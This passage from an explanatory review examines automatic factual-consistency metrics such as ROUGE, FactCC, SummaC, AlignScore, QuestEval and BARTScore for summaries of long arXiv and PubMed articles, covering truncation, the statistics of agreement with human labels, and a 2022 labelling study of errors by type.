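# Checking the factual consistency of summaries of long scientific and biomedical articles

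## What factual consistency is and how metrics score it

Automatic summarisation programs write short versions of longer texts. Extractive programs copy sentences or phrases from the source. Abstractive programs put the content in new words and sometimes state things that the source does not support. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Kryściński, McCann and colleagues, 2019) cites several earlier studies that found such errors in up to 30% of summaries from the abstractive models of the time. Finding these errors by hand means checking the summary against its whole source, which is slow and, for technical texts, usually requires an expert. Researchers have therefore written programs, called factuality metrics, that score how well a source document supports a summary. They built and tested most of these metrics on news stories of a few hundred words, whereas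 scientific articles are roughly ten times as long.

### Supported by the source, whether or not it is true

A summary is factually consistent if its source document supports every statement in it. Some papers call this faithfulness. Kryściński and colleagues define it in terms of entailment, which means each statement must follow from the document. Under this definition, consistency depends only on the document, not on whether the statements are true in the world.

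Suppose an article reports a trial in which 212 adults with type 2 diabetes took the drug metformin for six months and their blood glucose fell. A summary of the article says, "Metformin acts mainly by reducing the glucose that the liver releases." This is standard pharmacology, but if the article never describes how the drug works, it doesn't support the sentence, and the summary is inconsistent. Conversely, if the article misprints 212 as 221 and the summary repeats 221, the summary is consistent with the article even though the number is wrong.

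Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, call a summary like the first one "accurate but inconsistent". They use the distinction to separate consistency checking from fact checking, where a program compares a claim with a whole body of knowledge. They ignore accuracy partly because earlier labelling of news summaries had shown that the unsupported material summarisers added was mostly false as well. That finding applied to models from around 2020. Current language models contain far more medical and scientific knowledge, so true but unsupported additions are probably more common now, and the definition labellers follow matters more.

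The rule can be very strict. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) discusses a news summary that names Peveril Point. Replacing the name with "a cliff" would make the summary inconsistent, because the article doesn't mention that Peveril Point is technically a cliff. A labeller who knew the coast might well mark it consistent anyway. Physicists who label summaries of physics papers often have similar background knowledge, so they might make the same mistake.

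Consistency is separate from relevance. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) defined consistency for its labellers as factual alignment with the source, and relevance as the selection of important content from it. A summary of the metformin trial that mentioned only the storage temperature of the blood samples could be perfectly consistent while leaving out all the important content. Some of the metrics below combine the two properties into one number.

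### Scientific articles as test material

Most work on summarising long scientific texts uses two data sets that Cohan, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2018) collected for *A Discourse-Aware Attention Model for Abstractive Summarization of Long Documents*. One comes from arXiv, a repository of papers mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science, and the other from PubMed, a biomedical repository. Each training or test example pairs a full article with its abstract, which serves as the summary. The PubMed set has 133,000 articles averaging 3,016 words, with abstracts averaging 203 words. The arXiv set has 215,000 articles averaging 4,938 words, with abstracts averaging 220 words.

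The arXiv articles in samples that people later labelled for consistency are often longer than that. Zhong and Litman (2025), in *Discourse-Driven Evaluation*, count 6,236 words per article in one such sample and 4,407 in another. Articles in their samples from the two main sources of news summaries are much shorter. They average 361 words in XSum, which uses the first sentence of a news article as the summary of the rest, and 519 in CNN/DailyMail, which uses editors' bullet-point highlights. The summaries are about 20 words long for XSum, 52 for CNN/DailyMail, and around 200 for the scientific sets.

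When preparing the text of the papers, Cohan and colleagues deleted figures and tables, replaced formulas and citations with placeholders, and dropped everything after the conclusion. If an abstract quotes a number that the paper gives only in a table, the text that a metric receives doesn't support that number, even though the full paper does. One abstract that Cohan and colleagues print, on a way of storing data in hash tables, reports a "relatively high load factor" but has a placeholder where the value should be.

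### Counting shared words

ROUGE is the oldest of the metrics here, from 2004, and still the default score in summarisation research. It compares a summary with a reference summary written by a person and counts the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that the two share. Precision P is the number of shared n-grams divided by the number in the machine's summary, recall R is the number shared divided by the number in the reference, and the score combines them:

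ROUGE-n = 2PR / (P + R)

A variant, ROUGE-L, uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

ROUGE can give a high score to a sentence that contradicts the reference. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) illustrates this with the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and the same sentence with "not" added after "am". The negated version has eight words and shares seven with the original, so precision is 7/8, recall is 7/7 and ROUGE-1 is 0.93. For pairs of adjacent words, precision is 5/7, recall is 5/6 and ROUGE-2 is 0.77.

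ROUGE only counts overlapping words and phrases, so it has no input limit and can compare a summary directly with its source document. This use requires no reference summary, but the score then depends heavily on the summary's length. If a 203-word summary copied every word from a 3,016-word article, precision would be 1, but recall could not exceed 203/3,016, or about 0.07, and the ROUGE-1 F1 score could not exceed about 0.13. A longer summary copied the same way would score higher because of its length alone.

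### Entailment models

The second family starts from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. This is nearly the definition of consistency when the first text is the summary and the second is the document, but early attempts to use NLI models directly failed. Kryściński and colleagues trained a model on MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs for entailment, and it scored 51.5% on their test of summary sentences, where guessing gives 50%.

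Kryściński and colleagues generated new training data for their own metric, FactCC. They started with random sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles. Each sentence counts as consistent with its article, and so does a paraphrase made by machine-translating it into another language and back. To make inconsistent examples, simple rules negate a verb, swap a pronoun, or replace a name or number with another from the same article. Another rule occasionally duplicates or deletes words to imitate clumsy generated text. This produced about a million examples, half consistent and half inconsistent. They used these to train BERT, a language model for classifying text, to judge whether a summary sentence is consistent with an article. On 503 hand-labelled sentences, FactCC reached 74% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally.

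The rules also limit what FactCC can learn. Every consistent training example restates a single sentence from the article, so nothing in the training data resembles a scientific abstract that compresses two pages of results into one line. Most of FactCC's mistakes on the test set involved breaches of common sense, which Kryściński and colleagues could not express as rules. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021), a survey, raises the same objection in general terms, arguing that nobody can simulate every type of error.

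Laban and colleagues located the trouble elsewhere. Entailment models learn from pairs of single sentences, and whole documents are a different kind of input. They give an example in which a model assigned a probability of 0.91 that a document entailed a three-sentence summary, although no sentence in the document supported the third one. Their metric SummaC therefore splits both texts. It runs the model on every pair of one document sentence and one summary sentence and arranges the entailment probabilities in a grid. For that example, with four document sentences (rows) and three summary sentences (columns), the grid is:

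| | Summary 1 | Summary 2 | Summary 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Document 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the highest value from each column, here 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, to get a score of 0.67. Without the third sentence, the summary would score 0.985. A second version, SummaC-Conv, sorts all the values in each column into 50 bins and passes the counts through a small trained layer, which makes the score less dependent on a single extreme value.

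The two groups disagree about how much text to compare at a time. Kryściński and colleagues rejected comparing sentence with sentence because a summary sentence may draw on several places in the document, and a document sentence may make sense only alongside its neighbours. Both problems apply to SummaC, but on news, comparing sentences was more accurate. With a model trained on MNLI alone, balanced accuracy (defined below) rose from 56% with undivided texts to 73% with sentence pairs. In pilot experiments, the undivided approach failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. Bishop, Xie and Ananiadou (2023), in *LongDocFACTScore*, count 124 sentences in the average PubMed article and 249 in the average arXiv article.

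AlignScore, which Zha and colleagues published in 2023, sits between the two. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024), in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*, describe how it works. The underlying model, RoBERTa (a close relative of BERT), learned from 4.7 million examples of seven tasks, among them entailment, question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. To score a summary, AlignScore cuts the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens (words or pieces of words), estimates for every chunk dᵢ and every summary sentence sⱼ the probability that the chunk supports the sentence, keeps the best chunk for each sentence, and averages over the n sentences:

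AlignScore = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ p(supported | dᵢ, sⱼ)

A chunk of 350 tokens holds a dozen or so sentences, so it usually keeps evidence from one paragraph together but separates evidence in the methods from evidence in the results. The same paper shows how brittle the scores can be. A sentence about the Blue Ridge Mountains scored 0.98 with their height written as "2,000 ft" and 0.02 with "2000 ft". Misspelling Marie Louise as "Mari Louze" in another sentence lowered the score only from 0.99 to 0.97. Both failures look worrying for scientific text, with its numbers and near-identical names of genes and compounds.

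When a metric averages over sentences, one unsupported sentence lowers the score less in a longer summary. In Laban's example, one unsupported sentence out of three lowered the score from 0.985 to 0.67. An arXiv summary has about eleven sentences. If ten of them scored 0.985 and the eleventh scored 0.04, the average would be 0.90, so one clear fabrication may lower the score no more than slight uncertainty spread across the other ten sentences.

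### Questions and answers

QuestEval (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) is based on the idea that a consistent summary and its source should give the same answers to the same questions. It uses T5, a model that turns one text into another, to write questions from the summary and answer them from the source, and vice versa.

In the first direction, the program picks out the names and nouns of the summary as candidate answers and generates a question for each. It discards any question that the answering model cannot get right from the summary itself. Then it answers the remaining questions from the source document and measures how many words the two answers share. Let Q(S) be the set of question–answer pairs (q, r) from summary S, and A(D, q) the answer to q from document D. Then:

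Precision = (1/|Q(S)|) Σ F1(A(D, q), r)

F1 combines precision and recall as in ROUGE, but is applied to the words of the two answers. In the metformin trial example, the summary yields the answer "212 adults" and the question "Who took metformin?" If the answer from the article is "212 adults with type 2 diabetes", both words of the summary's answer appear among the article's six, and F1 is 0.5 even though both answers are right. Abbreviations, which are common in biomedical writing, can lower the score further. Scialom and colleagues point out that "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" share no words and score 0.

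The second direction starts from questions about the source and estimates how likely the summary is to contain some answer to each:

Recall = Σ W(q, D) · (1 − p(no answer | S, q)) / Σ W(q, D)

The weight W(q, D) reflects how important the question is. It comes from a separate model that learned from CNN/DailyMail which questions human summaries of news stories tend to answer. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 · Precision · Recall / (Precision + Recall).

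Recall measures relevance, so QuestEval's full score is not a pure measure of consistency. On SummEval, the precision half alone correlated better with human judgements of consistency (0.47) than the full score did (0.42). This problem should be worse for long articles, because a 6,000-word article generates many questions and a 200-word summary can answer only a few. If every statement in the summary were right and recall were 0.1, the full score would be 0.18. The weights are meant to prevent this by discounting minor questions, but they reflect what news editors find important. Laban and colleagues left the weights out when they tested QuestEval because the weights lowered its results on their validation data. They also found QuestEval slow, at 23 documents a minute against 433 for SummaC-Conv.

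### The probability of the summary

BART is a model that, like T5, takes one text and generates another, and it assigns a probability to each next token. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, use those probabilities directly. BARTScore feeds the source document x to the model, steps through the m tokens of the existing summary y₁, …, yₘ, and records how probable each one was, given the document and the tokens before it. Yuan and colleagues write the score as a sum of logarithms with equal weights. With the division by length, as *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) states it, the score is the mean log-probability:

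BARTScore = (1/m) Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

For a summary of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the logarithms are −0.11, −0.69 and −2.30, and the score is their mean, −1.03. Scores are always negative, and no natural threshold separates consistent summaries from inconsistent ones, so the scores are used to rank summaries.

BARTScore is fast and needs no labelled data or training beyond BART's own. However, it measures how likely the summary is as a continuation of the document, so copied sentences and common statements both tend to score well. The sentence about metformin and the liver could get a good score against an article that never mentions the liver, because BART's training data contained similar sentences. A correct statement in unusual words gets a poor score. Yuan and colleagues also found that BARTScore was worse at telling good extractive systems from bad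 ones than at ranking abstractive systems.

### What truncation hides

Most of these models accept only a limited number of tokens. BERT accepts 512, and in FactCC the summary sentence takes up part of that. BART accepts 1,024. T5 has no fixed limit, but its developers trained it on sequences of 512 tokens, and the computation required grows quickly with longer inputs. When a document is too long, the program usually keeps the beginning and cuts off the rest. Bishop and colleagues estimate that metrics of this kind discard more than half of a long source on average. The table compares the models' limits with the average article lengths they report, 3,209 tokens for PubMed and 6,515 for arXiv.

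| Metric | What it compares at one time | Share of an average PubMed article it covers | Share of an average arXiv article |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE | two whole texts | all | all |
| FactCC | up to 512 tokens, including one summary sentence | under 16% | under 8% |
| QuestEval | about 512 tokens of source | about 16% | about 8% |
| BARTScore | up to 1,024 tokens of source | about 32% | about 16% |
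| SummaC | one source sentence and one summary sentence | all, in 124 steps per summary sentence | all, in 249 steps |
| AlignScore | one chunk of about 350 tokens and one summary sentence | all, in about 10 chunks | all, in about 19 |

Truncating the source to 512 tokens does little harm for a typical CNN/DailyMail story. In a scientific article, however, the first 512 tokens cover only about 20 sentences, which is part of the introduction. An abstract normally covers the problem, methods, results and conclusions, so the support for most of a good summary is in the text that was cut.

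Truncation can make a correct sentence about the results look unsupported, because the metric never receives the results section. It can also make a false sentence look supported. Suppose the introduction of the metformin article states the hypothesis that the drug lowers blood pressure, and the results section reports that it did not. A summary claiming the effect would agree with all the text the metric received. Still, truncation does not always make a metric's ranking of summaries useless, since summaries that copy a lot from the introduction may also be careful elsewhere. BARTScore, which is limited to 1,024 tokens, later ranked PubMed and arXiv summaries better than one might expect.

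SummaC and AlignScore avoid truncation, but both score a summary sentence entirely or largely by its best-matching passage, so the more passages an article has, the more likely one is to score high by accident. AlignScore's fixed chunks also run across section and paragraph boundaries, which Zhong and Litman think makes correct sentences harder to verify.

### Testing a metric against human labels

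To test a metric, researchers have people label a set of summaries for consistency, run the metric on the same summaries, and compute how well its scores agree with the labels. They measure agreement in several ways, and the resulting numbers are not interchangeable.

Some collections label each summary as either consistent or inconsistent. For these, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of consistent summaries that the metric accepts and the share of inconsistent ones that it rejects. A metric that accepts every summary gets 50%, whatever the proportion of consistent summaries. Balanced accuracy requires a cut-off score, which Laban and colleagues chose separately for each collection using validation data. AUC, which needs no cut-off, is the probability that the metric scores a randomly chosen consistent summary above a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Random scoring gives an AUC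 of 0.5.

Where the labels are graded, researchers use correlations, all of which run from −1 to 1. Pearson's correlation measures how close the relation between the two sets of scores is to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for ranks. Kendall's tau counts pairs. Take five summaries, with the share of their sentences that people found supported and the score from some metric:

| Summary | Human score | Metric score |
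| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.50 |

Five summaries form ten pairs. The metric ranks eight of these pairs in the same order as people do. It ranks C above B and E above D, while people prefer B and D. Tau is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

With the same five summaries and the same metric scores, AUC still depends on the labelling rule. If only A counts as consistent, AUC is 1 because the metric scores A above the other four. If a more lenient rule also counts B as consistent, there are six pairs of a consistent and an inconsistent summary. The metric gets one pair wrong by scoring C above B, so AUC falls to 5/6, or 0.83.

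A tau of 0.6 sounds respectable, but with five summaries luck could easily produce it. Of the 120 possible orders of five items, 14 agree with the human order in at least eight pairs, so a metric that ranked at random would reach 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. For larger sets there is a formula. If metric and labels have nothing to do with each other, tau varies around zero with a standard error of

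√[ 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) ]

where n is the number of summaries. For n = 5 this gives 0.41. Bishop and colleagues computed their correlations on sets of 45 and 40 summaries of scientific articles. The formula gives √(190/17,820) = 0.10 for 45 and √(170/14,040) = 0.11 for 40. Chance alone therefore produces values up to about 0.2 in either direction, and a metric with a tau of 0.15 on such a set may be measuring nothing.

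The formula assumes that the summaries are independent and that no two have the same score. Neither assumption holds for these sets. The 45 summaries come from 15 articles with three summaries each, and the 40 come from 20 articles with two each, so a difficult article affects several data points. Ties are common because each human score is an average of a few yes-or-no decisions. (Statistical software usually reports a variant, tau-b, that corrects for ties.) The true uncertainty is probably larger than 0.10, and how much larger depends on how similar the summaries of one article are. The formula also can't be used to judge whether one metric is better than another. Both metrics score the same summaries, so their errors are correlated, and comparing them requires a separate test, such as one that repeatedly resamples the articles.

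### The news collections and their results

For SummEval, Fabbri and colleagues collected summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles written by 16 models. Five crowd workers and three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on consistency and three other qualities. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was only 0.41 in the first round. It rose to 0.71 after they reviewed the cases where they differed and could see each other's scores. The crowd workers' ratings barely correlated with the experts'. So even for short news stories, which metric looked good could depend on who rated the summaries.

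SummEval also shows that a metric can rank models well for consistency by rewarding copying. Fabbri and colleagues averaged each model's scores and compared the resulting ranking with the experts' ranking for consistency. ROUGE-3, which counts shared runs of three words, had a tau of 0.71. The share of word pairs in the summary that do not occur in the source, a simple count, had a tau of −0.54. Most models of the time copied heavily, and the ones that copied less made more errors. With 16 models, the standard error is 0.19, so chance is unlikely to explain either figure, but it could explain ROUGE-L's 0.15. The relation was much weaker for individual summaries. Scialom and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.18 for ROUGE-1, even with eleven reference summaries per article, and 0.42 for QuestEval with no reference summaries.

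FRANK covers about 2,250 summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles. Three crowd workers labelled each summary using seven error types, which FRANK groups into errors within a statement, errors in the links between statements, and content that cannot be verified from the source. A third of the summaries are consistent. In tests by Laban and colleagues, QuestEval and SummaC-Conv both reached a balanced accuracy of 82% on FRANK, while FactCC reached 59% on FRANK and 76% on its own test set. Across six datasets, SummaC-Conv averaged 74%, QuestEval 69% and FactCC 63%.

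AggreFact pools earlier collections of this kind. Zhong and Litman use 558 of its summaries from XSum and 559 from CNN/DailyMail, all from the stronger fine-tuned summarisers. AlignScore came later than the other metrics and did better on most of the news sets. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues that also exposed its trouble with "2000 ft", its average AUC over five of the six collections compiled by Laban and colleagues was 0.83, against 0.81 for SummaC and 0.72 for QuestEval. Wang and colleagues also tested it on passages from computational linguistics papers, with unsupported statements written by ChatGPT, where its AUC was between 0.59 and 0.75.

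The clearest sign of instability comes from QAGS, a labelled dataset that shares its name with a question-answering metric. Wang and colleagues created both in 2020. The dataset contains 235 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles and 239 of XSum articles. Three crowd workers judged each sentence, and a summary's score is the share of its sentences that the majority accepted. Yuan and colleagues later ran several metrics on both sets of summaries, and the table gives the metrics' Pearson correlations with the human scores. The last row gives results cited by Bishop and colleagues for G-Eval, a metric based on the language model GPT-4.

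| Metric | QAGS-CNN/DailyMail | QAGS-XSum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| QAGS | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| BARTScore | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| BARTScore, with BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail summaries | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| G-Eval | 0.63 | 0.56 |

BARTScore was the best of the unmodified metrics on one set of English news summaries, but its scores had no relation to the labels on another set of English news summaries labeled by the same team.

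Noisy labels may be part of the explanation. Agreement among the crowd workers was 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 for XSum, and noise lowers every correlation. An XSum summary is also a single sentence, so its human score is nearly always 0 or 1. But G-Eval reached 0.56 against the same labels, so they contain a good deal of signal that the older metrics missed. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to abstraction: XSum summaries reword the article much more, so a metric that works largely by recognising copied text has little to match. Length can't be the cause, since XSum articles are shorter than those from CNN/DailyMail.

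## The 2022 labelling of arXiv summaries by error type

Until 2022, researchers could hardly check whether results on news carry over to scientific articles, because so few summaries of long documents had human labels. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) compared summarisers on arXiv papers but left out factual consistency. The researchers had tried several adaptations of an entailment metric, but these had "almost no discriminative ability". The same group then collected human labels for *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022). Three people searched 408 summaries of long documents, half of them summaries of arXiv papers, for errors, and the group compared fourteen metrics with the results. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these labels to test a newer set of metrics in *LLM-ReSum*.

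### Twelve summarisers and three labellers

Koh and colleagues trained their own summarisers to produce summaries for labelling. They started from BART and from PEGASUS, a similar model that learned by regenerating whole sentences removed from a text. Both accept 1,024 tokens. The team also built versions that accept 4,000 and 8,000 tokens using Longformer, a design that reduces the computation needed for long inputs by comparing each token only with its neighbours.

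Half of the summarisers, the "lead" versions, take the beginning of the document up to their limit, while the other half, the "oracle" versions, take sentences from anywhere in it. A program picks these sentences one by one to maximise ROUGE-2 against the human-written summary. Koh and colleagues concede that this counts as cheating at test time, since it uses the text that the model should produce. They did it to imitate a perfect version of systems that select sentences and then summarise them.

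Koh and colleagues combined two models, three input limits and two ways of choosing the input to make twelve summarisers. They trained all twelve on arXiv and again on GovReport, a collection of long reports by US government research agencies with expert-written summaries. They only quoted the published ROUGE scores of two other systems, TDT and DYLE, for comparison, but Nguyen and colleagues list these two among the twelve.

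These summarisers are now outdated, as a current language model can summarise a whole paper without any of these techniques. A metric that detects the errors of old models may also miss those of newer ones. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) reports such a difference between two earlier generations of models. On CNN/DailyMail, entailment metrics did significantly better on summaries from models without pretraining than on summaries from pretrained models such as BART.

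Koh and colleagues sampled 17 documents from each collection and took all twelve summaries of each, giving 204 summaries per collection and 4,190 sentences in total. The labellers were three volunteers, whom Koh and colleagues describe as a finance professional with an accounting qualification and two PhD students, one in public health and one in computer science. All three judged every sentence. A summary's consistency score is the share of its sentences without an error, averaged over the three labellers. The labellers also scored relevance, which is the share of the main ideas in the human-written summary that the machine's summary contains.

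None of the three was a physicist or a mathematician, although physics and mathematics make up much of arXiv. A layperson can check a name or a number against a physics paper, but a paraphrase that subtly changes a result is much harder to catch, so the labels probably miss some such errors.

Fleiss' kappa for agreement on consistency was 0.52, compared with 0.58 among FRANK's crowd workers. Koh and colleagues also report that on average 84% of the labellers sided with the majority. These two figures can't both describe yes-or-no judgements of the same sentences. Three labellers either agree or split two to one, so 84% implies that they agreed unanimously on 52% of sentences (0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 2/3 = 0.84). Any two labellers would then agree 68% of the time. Chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is at least 50%, so kappa could be no higher than (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. FRANK's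 figures, 0.58 and 91%, are compatible by the same calculation. Perhaps one of Koh's figures describes the choice of error type instead, but if the true kappa for consistency was nearer 0.36, the labels are less reliable than the reported 0.52 suggests.

The released data also contain some examples in which the summary's label does not match those of its sentences. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) dropped some examples for this reason when they reused the labels in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks*.

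### Seven types of error

The error types come from FRANK. Suppose a source contains these statements: "Doctors tested the kidney function of 212 adults with type 2 diabetes. The adults then took metformin for six months. Their blood glucose fell, and some of them later lost weight." The table gives a faulty summary for each type.

| Error type | What is wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicate | the verb or relation | Metformin raised the adults' blood glucose. |
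| Entity | who or what takes part, or one of their attributes | 212 adults with type 1 diabetes took metformin. |
| Circumstance | time, place, manner or similar detail | The adults took metformin for six weeks. |
| Coreference | a pronoun or other reference has the wrong antecedent, or none | Doctors tested kidney function. They then took metformin. |
| Discourse link | the order of statements or the causal link between them | The adults lost weight, which lowered their blood glucose. |
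| Out of article | the source does not contain the information | Metformin reduces the glucose that the liver releases. |
| Grammatical | the sentence is too garbled to mean anything | Metformin the adults have glucose fell taken. |

A sentence can contain several errors, and people find it harder to name an error's type than to notice the error. When all three of FRANK's crowd workers agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the type of error had a kappa of only 0.39. Koh and colleagues don't report agreement on error types separately.

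### Where the content of a summary lies in the source

In a separate study, Koh and colleagues measured how much a model misses by reading only the beginning of a document. They used 700 arXiv papers and 100 government reports with human-written summaries. For each summary sentence, people located the first paragraph in the source that contains its idea. If that paragraph lies beyond a model's input limit, the model misses the idea.

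A limit of 1,000 tokens keeps about 20% of the content, a limit of 4,000 about 60%, and a limit of 8,000 about 80%. The second 1,000 tokens hold more of the content than the first. In an average arXiv article, the first 1,000 tokens make up about 16% of the text and the first 4,000 about 62%, close to their shares of the content, so abstracts draw on the article almost evenly. In CNN/DailyMail stories, by contrast, an earlier study found 60% of the most important sentences in the first third.

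A metric with BARTScore's usual limit of 1,024 tokens would therefore lack the evidence for about four in five sentences of a typical author's abstract. But a machine summariser that receives only the first 1,000 tokens of an article must either take its content from that text or invent it, so a metric with the same limit has all the text the summary could have drawn on. Truncation would do more harm to the scores of the other ten summarisers, which received text from later in the article.

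Longer inputs helped the summarisers less than the 80% figure would lead one to expect. BART's ROUGE-1 on arXiv rose only from 43.8 to 46.6 when its input limit went from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Each additional 1,000 tokens raised BART's human scores for relevance by 2.8 percentage points and for consistency by 2.0. This fits the idea that a model given only the introduction has to guess the results. The gains for PEGASUS were 0.3 and 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

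### Why the government reports produced more errors

On average, 35% of the arXiv summaries and 81% of the GovReport summaries contained at least one error. PEGASUS had the lowest error rate on both datasets, with 21% on arXiv when given the first 8,000 tokens and 60% on GovReport when given 1,000 oracle tokens. Each of these rates is based on 17 summaries, so small differences between models mean little, but PEGASUS made fewer errors than BART in most settings.

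Koh and colleagues attribute the gap between the collections mainly to how the texts were prepared. Cohan and colleagues had cleaned the arXiv articles heavily, whereas the GovReport documents closely resemble the originals, and errors in entities, circumstances and coreference were much rarer on arXiv. Cleaning removes some opportunities for error, since a summary can't get a formula wrong if a placeholder has replaced it. PubMed articles were processed differently. According to *A Divide-and-Conquer Approach to the Summarization of Long Documents* (2020), their equations were converted to plain text and their citation markers were removed. The arXiv error rate may therefore not hold for PubMed. Discourse-link errors, by contrast, were more common on arXiv than on GovReport. Koh and colleagues think this is because summarising arXiv papers requires more rewording.

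Summary length probably explains more of the gap than cleaning does. By the count of Zhang and colleagues, the arXiv summaries in this collection average 6.2 sentences and the GovReport summaries 15.1. Suppose every sentence has the same independent chance e of containing an error. Then the arXiv rate gives

1 − (1 − e)^6.2 = 0.35, so e ≈ 0.067

and a summary of 15.1 sentences would contain an error with probability 1 − 0.933^15.1 ≈ 0.65. Length alone would thus raise the rate from 35% to about 65%, which leaves 16 points for the cleaning and everything else. Errors tend to cluster in bad summaries, so the real effect of length is probably somewhat smaller. The labellers may also have played a part, since a finance professional is better placed to find mistakes in a government report than in a physics paper.

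### How the metrics ranked the summaries

The table shows Pearson correlations between the consistency scores and eleven of the metrics. OpenIE extracts subject–relation–object statements from the summary and the source text and matches them by similarity of meaning. FEQA and QUAL are question-answering metrics that generate questions from the summary. TE-MNLI is an entailment model that, unlike SummaC, compares each summary sentence with the whole source text.

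| Metric | Text it compared with the summary | arXiv | GovReport |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BARTScore, fine-tuned on the same collection | first 8,000 tokens of the source | 0.32 | 0.51 |
| SummaC | single source sentences | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| BARTScore, not fine-tuned | first 8,000 tokens of the source | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| FactCC | first 8,192 tokens of the source | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| OpenIE | statements from the source | 0.20 | 0.33 |
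| QUAL | oracle summary, under 512 tokens | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| FEQA | oracle summary, under 512 tokens | 0.06 | −0.08 |
| TE-MNLI | oracle summary, under 512 tokens | −0.08 | −0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 | human-written summary | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| ROUGE-2 | human-written summary | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| ROUGE-L | human-written summary | −0.16 | −0.08 |

Even the best metrics did poorly on arXiv. A correlation of 0.32 means that the metric accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the human scores. If the 204 summaries were independent, the 95% confidence interval around 0.32 would run from 0.19 to 0.44, and since they come from only 17 articles, the true interval is probably wider. The order of the top five metrics on arXiv could easily change with another 17 articles. (The paper's own p-values are not much help here. It gives p = 0.02 for a Spearman correlation of 0.06 on GovReport, whereas 204 independent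 summaries would give about 0.4.)

ROUGE's slightly negative correlations with consistency may result from the study's design. Six of the twelve summarisers received sentences chosen to maximise ROUGE-2. Their summaries scored higher on ROUGE but often contained more errors than those of the lead versions, perhaps because sentences taken from different places make an incoherent text. When half the pool consists of these oracle summaries, high ROUGE will tend to accompany low consistency. The sign also depends on the variant of ROUGE, since ROUGE-1 recall had a correlation of +0.18 with consistency on arXiv. ROUGE-1 had the highest correlation with relevance, 0.29 on arXiv and 0.53 on GovReport, but the labellers had scored relevance against the same human-written summary that ROUGE uses.

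Differences between summarisers can also inflate a metric's correlation with human scores. Pagnoni and colleagues found that FEQA's scores rose with the human scores across all of FRANK but hardly at all within the output of any one model. FEQA's scores reflected which model and data set a summary came from, so they report partial correlations, which remove the effect of both. Koh and colleagues do not correct for this. Because PEGASUS made fewer errors, a metric that merely detected its style would correlate somewhat with their human scores.

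With that caveat, the news results from FRANK give a rough idea of how much length matters. FactCC's correlations of 0.22 on arXiv and 0.28 on GovReport fall between its 0.36 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.07 on XSum. FEQA had almost no correlation even on news, with −0.01 and 0.02. GovReport documents are longer than arXiv articles, at 9,409 tokens on average, yet the better metrics mostly had higher correlations on GovReport.

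The spread of the human scores may partly explain this. Roughly two-thirds of the arXiv summaries contain no error, so their scores tie at or near the top and a metric can do little to rank them correctly. GovReport scores vary more. GovReport summaries also copy longer passages from the source, which makes them easier to check.

### What the metrics received instead of the article

Koh and colleagues had to adapt most of the metrics to long documents. They used Longformer to extend BARTScore and FactCC to about 8,000 tokens. For FactCC, they also generated new artificial errors and retrained the model. Fine-tuning each metric took about four days per collection on one graphics card.

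SummaC needed no extension because it compares single sentences. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that the original SummaC program uses only the first 100 sentences and ignores sentences shorter than ten tokens. Koh and colleagues do not mention lifting these restrictions. If they left them in place, SummaC reached 0.32 while using about 40% of an average arXiv article. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SummaC did better without the restrictions.

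Koh and colleagues gave FEQA, QUAL and TE-MNLI an oracle summary instead of the article. This summary is a selection of source sentences that fits within 512 tokens. It avoids blind truncation but changes what the metrics measure. The selection depends on the human-written abstract, so the metrics are no longer reference-free. A summary sentence that correctly reports a detail from the methods section will look unsupported if the abstract omits that detail, so the score partly measures relevance. The selection also resembles the input of the oracle summarisers, whose summaries probably match it well despite their additional errors, which would lower the correlation.

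The low figures for these three metrics are therefore weak evidence of how they would do with the full text. The substitution may not matter much for FEQA, which did badly on news too. TE-MNLI could have been affected more, but even with suitable input it compares a sentence with many others at once, and that also worked badly on news.

### Which errors each metric misses

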